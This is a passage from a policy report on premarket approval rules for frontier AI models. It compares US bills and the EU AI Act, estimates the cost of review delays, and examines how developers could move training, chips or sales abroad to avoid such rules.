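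Even if companies now need permission in practice, this is a poor example of a premarket proof rule because developers may not know what standard they have to meet. Without knowing it, they can't work toward it or cite it if officials refuse permission. Seed companies in Europe faced a similar problem.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers do not need approval before release, though the European Commission can ask them to restrict or withdraw a model and fine them if they refuse. The Act separately requires checks before sale for AI systems in high-risk uses. American state laws on frontier models mostly require companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, an approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal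 Framework* describes as an emerging consensus.

### Which bills would shift the burden of proof

Congress had three main proposals before it in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what happens when the government takes no action:

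| Measure | Status | What the developer must do before release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Nothing; early access is officially voluntary | Release goes ahead |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Publish a report on the model and its risks (July version) | Release goes ahead |
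| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Undergo government tests and meet federal standards | Release apparently goes ahead if the model meets the standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill, announced 3 December | Obtain approval | Release stays illegal |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act makes the clearest change, because developers would have to wait for the regulator's approval. Independent organisations would do the testing. How far the Act shifted the burden of proof to developers would depend on the standard for approval. If the regulator had to approve a model unless it found a specific danger, much of the burden would stay with the government.

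Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the public or even the company's own staff used them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, quotes the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, as saying that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework". In practice, the draft would shift part of the burden of proof to developers, much like American drug law before 1962, when a company had to show safety but could start selling if the FDA did not object in time. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which would give them a reason to look for problems the standards miss.

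Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave the burden of proof mostly on the government. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from her office, the July version required large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, register with the government and report serious incidents. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials who wanted to stop a model would have to make the case against it, though they would have more information to use.

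Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft of its own. Its threshold for blocking a model is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Companies would know the threshold, but officials would have to show that a model could cross it, and current tests cannot provide that kind of estimate.

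The think tank Third Way defends mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch* and would accept either private verifiers or CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI, as the vetter. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that vetting, whoever does it, is only as good as the staff and tools behind it. An understaffed regulator would have to approve models it had barely examined or delay models for no good reason.

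### What a wait would cost

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a delay of d days costs 14 × d/365 points:

| Length of delay | Progress in that time |
|---|---|
| 30 days, the window in the executive order | 1.2 points |
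| 60 days | 2.3 points |
| 90 days | 3.5 points |
| 18 months, before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply | 21 points |
| 62 months, the average for human testing and review of a successful new drug in 1973–74 | 72 points |

A delay as long as drug approval would be absurd for AI. A wait of two or three months would be easier to defend, although *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. If five developers each released a model every 90 days and each review took 90 days, the regulator would have about five reviews under way at all times.

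The 60-to-90-day figure comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed waiting perhaps that long before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He did not propose this wait before every release.

If developers keep working during a 90-day review before each release, the public stays about 3.5 points behind where it would have been, but the gap does not grow. A wait before developers can use a model for research could slow progress itself. If each generation took a year to build and work on it could not start until the wait for the previous one ended, a 60-day wait would cut growth from 14 points a year to 12.0, and a 90-day wait would cut it to 11.2. After five years, the loss would be about 10 points with the 60-day wait and 14 with the 90-day wait. The real loss would probably be smaller, because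 researchers could keep working with older models, but it would grow if AI shortened the time between generations.

Index points don't measure lives or money, so they can't show whether a wait is worthwhile. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model is worth $100 million a day more to its users than the old one, and that the wait lasts 75 days. The delay costs $7.5 billion. If the accident people fear would do $1 trillion of damage, the wait must lower the chance of the accident by at least 0.75 percentage points to justify that cost.

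Nobody can currently measure such a small change in risk. A delay reduces risk only if people use the time. Evaluators could find a fault and make the developer fix it, or network defenders with early access could repair weaknesses that someone could exploit with a hacking model. If the model sat unused for 75 days, its users would lose the $7.5 billion and it would be just as dangerous on release.

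## Whether AI work could move to escape such a rule

A required test or waiting period does little good if the developer can continue elsewhere. The developer could train its models in a country without the rule, or stop selling in the country that has it. It would still need chips, electricity, skilled staff, money, the trained model and customers. Some of these can cross a border in minutes, while others take years or can't move at all.

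### What would have to move

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. A new data centre takes a long time to build and needs a grid connection, so a developer cannot quickly move its own to another country when a law passes. But it can rent a data centre there, and its engineers can run the training over the internet without moving.

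To cover a training run abroad, a law has to apply to the company or its employees wherever the chips are. American officials could punish Martin Cline for his gene therapy experiments in Israel and Italy because they funded his research in the United States.

AI researchers could emigrate, but few biologists did when their countries restricted their work. Germany may have lost about four gene scientists a year because of strict rules, and American stem cell researchers mostly found other funding or foreign partners. AI researchers may be more mobile than biologists because AI companies can pay much more than universities to relocate people, and the largest already have offices in several countries. Money is even easier to move. An investor in New York can fund a start-up in Abu Dhabi, although the start-up still has to find chips and people.

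A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. If it has a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, the file is two terabytes, and a ten-gigabit connection could send it abroad in under half an hour. Companies guard these files because they are so valuable, but a developer that publishes an open-weight model gives up control of the file, and a later law could not get the copies back.

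A company can leave Germany, but its customers there, such as hospitals and carmakers, will stay. The EU's AI Act relies on this. It applies when a developer sells an AI system in the EU or when people there use the system's output, even if the company and its servers are elsewhere.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looked for ways to obey the wording of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company might send a model's output to an employee outside the EU who makes the final decision about a European customer, then argue that the customer received a human decision. It might train its models abroad, because nobody has settled whether the Act's copyright duties cover training outside the EU. Or it might present commercial development as scientific research, which the Act exempts. The law was still new, and the paper found little documented use of such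 tactics.

Courts may not accept these arguments. When Google was sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it argued that the law did not apply because the relevant work took place on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

A developer can also escape such a rule by giving up its customers where the rule applies. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. A company with €50 million in European sales would not give up those sales to save €400,000, but a start-up with €200,000 in sales might.

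### Models and features withheld from Europe

The best count of delayed or withheld releases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these models in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% of its models in the EU and 15% in Britain.

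The count includes 68 delays and non-releases, apparently treating the EU and Britain as separate cases. GovAI tentatively identified regulation as the main cause of 56 of them, based on public sources. Another nine had causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its limits on training with personal data. It held back image, audio and live video features more than text.

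GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after GovAI's count ended. It is therefore too early to say that the Act has no effect.

Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law when it left, yet companies delayed fewer models there. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. So some companies were probably reacting to uncertainty as well as to the requirements. Delays became less common over time, perhaps because regulators had explained the rules. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies withheld no publicly released model from either market.

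Europeans seldom had to wait for the best model. GovAI found only one delay for a top-ranked model, a 71-day wait for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European software developers could build products with that model as soon as American developers could.

In a survey by ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, six in ten start-ups and small firms in the EU and Britain said they faced delayed access to frontier models. This is much higher than GovAI's 11%, but the two figures are compatible because a single late model can affect thousands of firms. However, ACT campaigns on regulation, and the answers don't show how long firms waited or what the delay cost them.

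GovAI counted models, but some of the most visible delays involved features built on them. Google launched AI Overviews, which answers search queries with generated text, in the United States in May 2024. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reported that the feature was expanding to a billion users in over 100 countries but was not yet available in Europe. American companies blamed data protection law, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms. Many European policymakers suspected the companies of delaying products to make a political point.

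OpenAI released its video generator Sora in late 2024, but it was still unavailable in the EU and Britain in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The EU's AI Act can't fully explain the delay, since it does not apply in Britain.

The most prominent case of 2026 concerned competition law. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would withhold its new assistant from European iPhones and iPads. It claimed that the DMA, as regulators interpreted it, would force it to give rival assistants almost unlimited access to a user's device. Apple had proposed phasing in an intermediary program over 18 months to control that access, and said the Commission had rejected every proposal. A Commission spokesman told reporters that the decision was Apple's alone and that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" prohibited the launch, according to Newsday (2026).

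Both accounts could be true, because a law can permit a product on terms its maker refuses to accept. Apple is still offering the assistant on Macs in the EU. Data protection law and the AI Act apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, so they probably don't explain why Apple treats the iPhone differently. Apple also said developers in the EU would be unable to test the features for iPhone apps, which gives an app maker in Berlin a reason to do that work elsewhere.

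These cases resemble the drug lag more than an industry moving abroad. The companies were developing their models mainly in the United States anyway, and European users got some of them late. Such delays can still matter. John Lidiard, who worked on the GovAI study, told Markeviciute (2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*) that policymakers should consider them when they design AI rules.

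American security policy may now be a larger obstacle for Europeans. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable restricted access by foreign nationals, and the company shut the models off for everyone because it could not reliably comply. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports this and also reports that OpenAI initially limited its own new model to the United States. The EU had to wait for Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

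### Chinese developers and rented chips

The clearest case of AI work crossing a border to avoid a rule involves Chinese companies and American export controls. The United States requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023 it has also required one for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries (Quartz, 2026), so a Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy the chips unless the seller had a licence.

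But a Malaysian data centre company could buy the chips and rent them out, and Chinese engineers could train models on them from China. As late as May 2026, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) said in guidance on the licence requirement that legitimate data centre operators did not have to stop their ongoing work.

These controls aim to keep computing power from a rival, however safe its models are, so they are not premarket proof rules. But they do show how easily a developer can separate its computing from its staff. A country that required approval for large training runs would face the same problem with its own companies.

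In November 2026 the government extended the controls to rented chips. BIS (2026) says the new rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the two main changes:

- A data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
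- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient qualifies as American-owned.

The rule took effect on 19 November, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

### Chinese models in American companies

American companies can also avoid domestic limits without moving anything by downloading a foreign model. Airbnb, for example, has used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its customer service assistant.

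Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called the Chinese model Qwen fast and cheap. Airbnb's use of Qwen is not displacement, because there was no American approval rule to escape. But using Chinese models would make such a rule easier to avoid. If the government held back an American model for three months, a company that already ran Chinese models on its own computers could use the newest Chinese model the day it was released.

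A law could forbid companies from using unapproved models, wherever they were developed. Large firms would probably obey, because auditors and employees could expose them. Stopping individuals from running downloaded models on their own computers would be much harder.

### Token sales after an American crackdown

There is little direct evidence on how AI companies respond to a new approval rule, but a study of digital tokens measured how another online industry responded to regulation. In an initial coin offering, a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens to investors around the world. In July 2017 the American securities regulator, the SEC, concluded that tokens sold by an investment fund called the DAO were securities. Its reasoning applied to many other tokens, so their sellers would have to register their offerings and disclose information to investors, or qualify for an exemption.

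Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted offerings in eight regions of the world for each month from 2014 to 2021. Token sales boomed everywhere in 2017 and 2018, so a simple rise in Europe would prove little. They therefore compared the change in Europe with the average change in the other seven regions:

| Offerings per region per month | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 | Change |
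|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.6 | 18.7 | +16.1 |
| Average of the other seven regions | 0.5 | 2.7 | +2.2 |
| Extra rise in Europe | | | +13.9 |

Much of the estimated increase of about 14 extra offerings a month reflects Europe's larger starting point. Monthly offerings in the other regions grew to 5.4 times their earlier level. If Europe's had grown at the same rate, it would have had about 14 a month, so only four or five of its actual 18.7 were extra. Europe's share of the world total rose from 43% to 50%. Sharma and colleagues also tested for proportional growth and still found a statistically significant shift.

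It is less clear that the extra offerings came from the United States. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the calculation for North America, they got a small positive number, 1.3, which implies about five more offerings a month there than before the SEC's report. If American sellers had left in large numbers, North America should have fallen behind the other regions. The figures don't show that, though offerings there might have grown faster without the report.

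Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the SEC caused the shift. Switzerland, Estonia and Malta were offering token sellers clear or friendly rules at the time. Excluding the main European centres for token sales, which included those three and Britain, lowers the estimate from 13.9 to 5.7. The study records where a seller was registered or had its headquarters, so some sellers may have changed their legal address while their programmers did not move. It does not measure fraud or losses, so it can't show whether the riskier offerings were the ones that moved.

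A token seller needs little more than a website and a legal entity. A frontier AI developer has data centres and a large staff, so it should find moving harder. Small firms that adapt open-weight models are more like token sellers, and a rule that covered them might well lead some to register elsewhere.

### Warnings that companies will leave

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if EU regulations went too far, according to a Reuters story cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The EU passed the AI Act the next year, but OpenAI stayed and kept releasing models there, sometimes late.

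A company loses nothing by giving a warning of this kind, and it may persuade lawmakers to weaken a bill. The warning isn't necessarily a bluff, since Apple did withhold its assistant. But withholding one product on some devices while still selling iPhones in Europe is a much smaller step than leaving.

Developers and politicians also warn that regulation would make a country lose the AI race, even if no company moved. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Vice President JD Vance said that year that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Evidence about where companies sell their models cannot test this claim, which depends on how much a rule slows domestic developers and whether foreign rivals accept similar limits.

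Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that a lead gained through looser rules would not last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that rules need not slow innovation, because clear ones reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Finally, he argues that a race without safeguards makes every country less secure by spreading tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

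GovAI's findings partly support the second argument, since delays seem to have become rarer as European regulators clarified the law. But they also show that regulation did delay products. Abiri's evidence on the link between regulation and innovation comes largely from environmental research, including the review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that strict rules cause small losses of trade and jobs. That finding counters predictions of disaster, but it doesn't show that rules help.

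If rivals catch up within months, a country loses little by slowing down to test its models. But its rule also adds little safety, because developers elsewhere will soon build an equally dangerous model. Abiri's case is therefore much stronger for rules that several countries adopt than for a strict rule in one.

### Ways to limit displacement

Each of the main remedies would block some ways of avoiding a premarket proof rule and leave others open:

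| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale or use in the market | Developing a model abroad and selling it at home without proof | Use inside the laboratory, release abroad, or giving up the market |
| Duties on cloud providers | Renting chips at home for an unapproved training run | Foreign providers, privately owned data centres and downloaded models |
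| Chip controls | Building large data centres in countries without the rule | Chips from other suppliers, smuggled chips and those already installed |
| Recognition of foreign tests | Skipping a market to avoid repeating the same tests | Choosing the most lenient tester |
| International agreement | Moving between member countries | Non-members, secret projects and published weights |

A market-access rule is the easiest kind to enforce against a company that wants the market's customers, but its power depends on the size of that market. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks both the EU's power to shape markets and the United States' direct influence over the AI industry. A developer that would accept strict terms to sell in the EU might choose not to sell in Britain if Britain imposed strict terms of its own.

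A strict market's rules can also protect people elsewhere when the developer sells one version everywhere. This depends on whether the developer can separate its users. Apple could withhold a feature from iPhones in the EU alone, but Anthropic had to shut off its models for everyone.

But a market-access rule takes effect only when someone sells a model or uses it in the territory. Before then, a company can train the model, connect it to the internet and let its own staff rely on it for months. In that time, someone could steal the weights, or the model could damage other people's computers in a test that went wrong. The AI Act's research exemption may widen this gap because, as Yew and colleagues point out, it does not clearly exclude commercial research.

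An activity rule on training or internal use, like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, would cover work inside the laboratory. But a developer can escape it by moving that work abroad while still selling to customers at home. A government worried about dangers from both laboratory work and products on the market therefore needs an activity rule and a rule on sales.

A market-access rule also doesn't stop harm from a model released abroad. If the United States barred the sale of a powerful hacking model to Americans, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack an American hospital. A country that bans gene drives faces the same problem when its neighbour releases them.

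Cloud providers could help enforce an activity rule. A law could require them to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and to refuse unapproved training runs. A provider can see how many chips a customer is using, even if it can't see what the customer is training. A developer could split its work among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold, though that would make training slower and more awkward. Many companies own their data centres, so the law would have to cover them directly.

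Chip controls reach further, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and the United States can attach conditions to their sale abroad. The November rule in effect requires foreign data centres to know who their customers are. Licences could support a safety rule in the same way if they required data centres to refuse unapproved training runs. That requirement would also give other countries a stronger reason to make their own chips, which would weaken the control over time.

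Recognising foreign tests would reduce developers' incentive to avoid a market. The FDA took a similar step in 1975, when it set conditions for accepting foreign drug trials. If the EU and Britain accepted the same evaluation of a model, the developer would pay for it once and could launch in both places at the same time. Smaller countries would especially benefit, because they could get a tested model without asking for separate evidence. But the countries would have to agree on who may do the testing. Under the old European rules, device makers could choose among more than 70 approval bodies, and an AI developer with that much choice would have reason to pick the least demanding.

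Of these remedies, only an international agreement directly addresses the lack of rules elsewhere. The United States and China both signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, but it did not oblige either to block a dangerous model. Abiri blames the idea of a race for limiting such agreements to statements of principle. A binding agreement between the two countries would cover most of today's frontier developers. Inspectors could look for large data centres by tracking chip purchases and electricity use, but smaller projects would be much harder to find.
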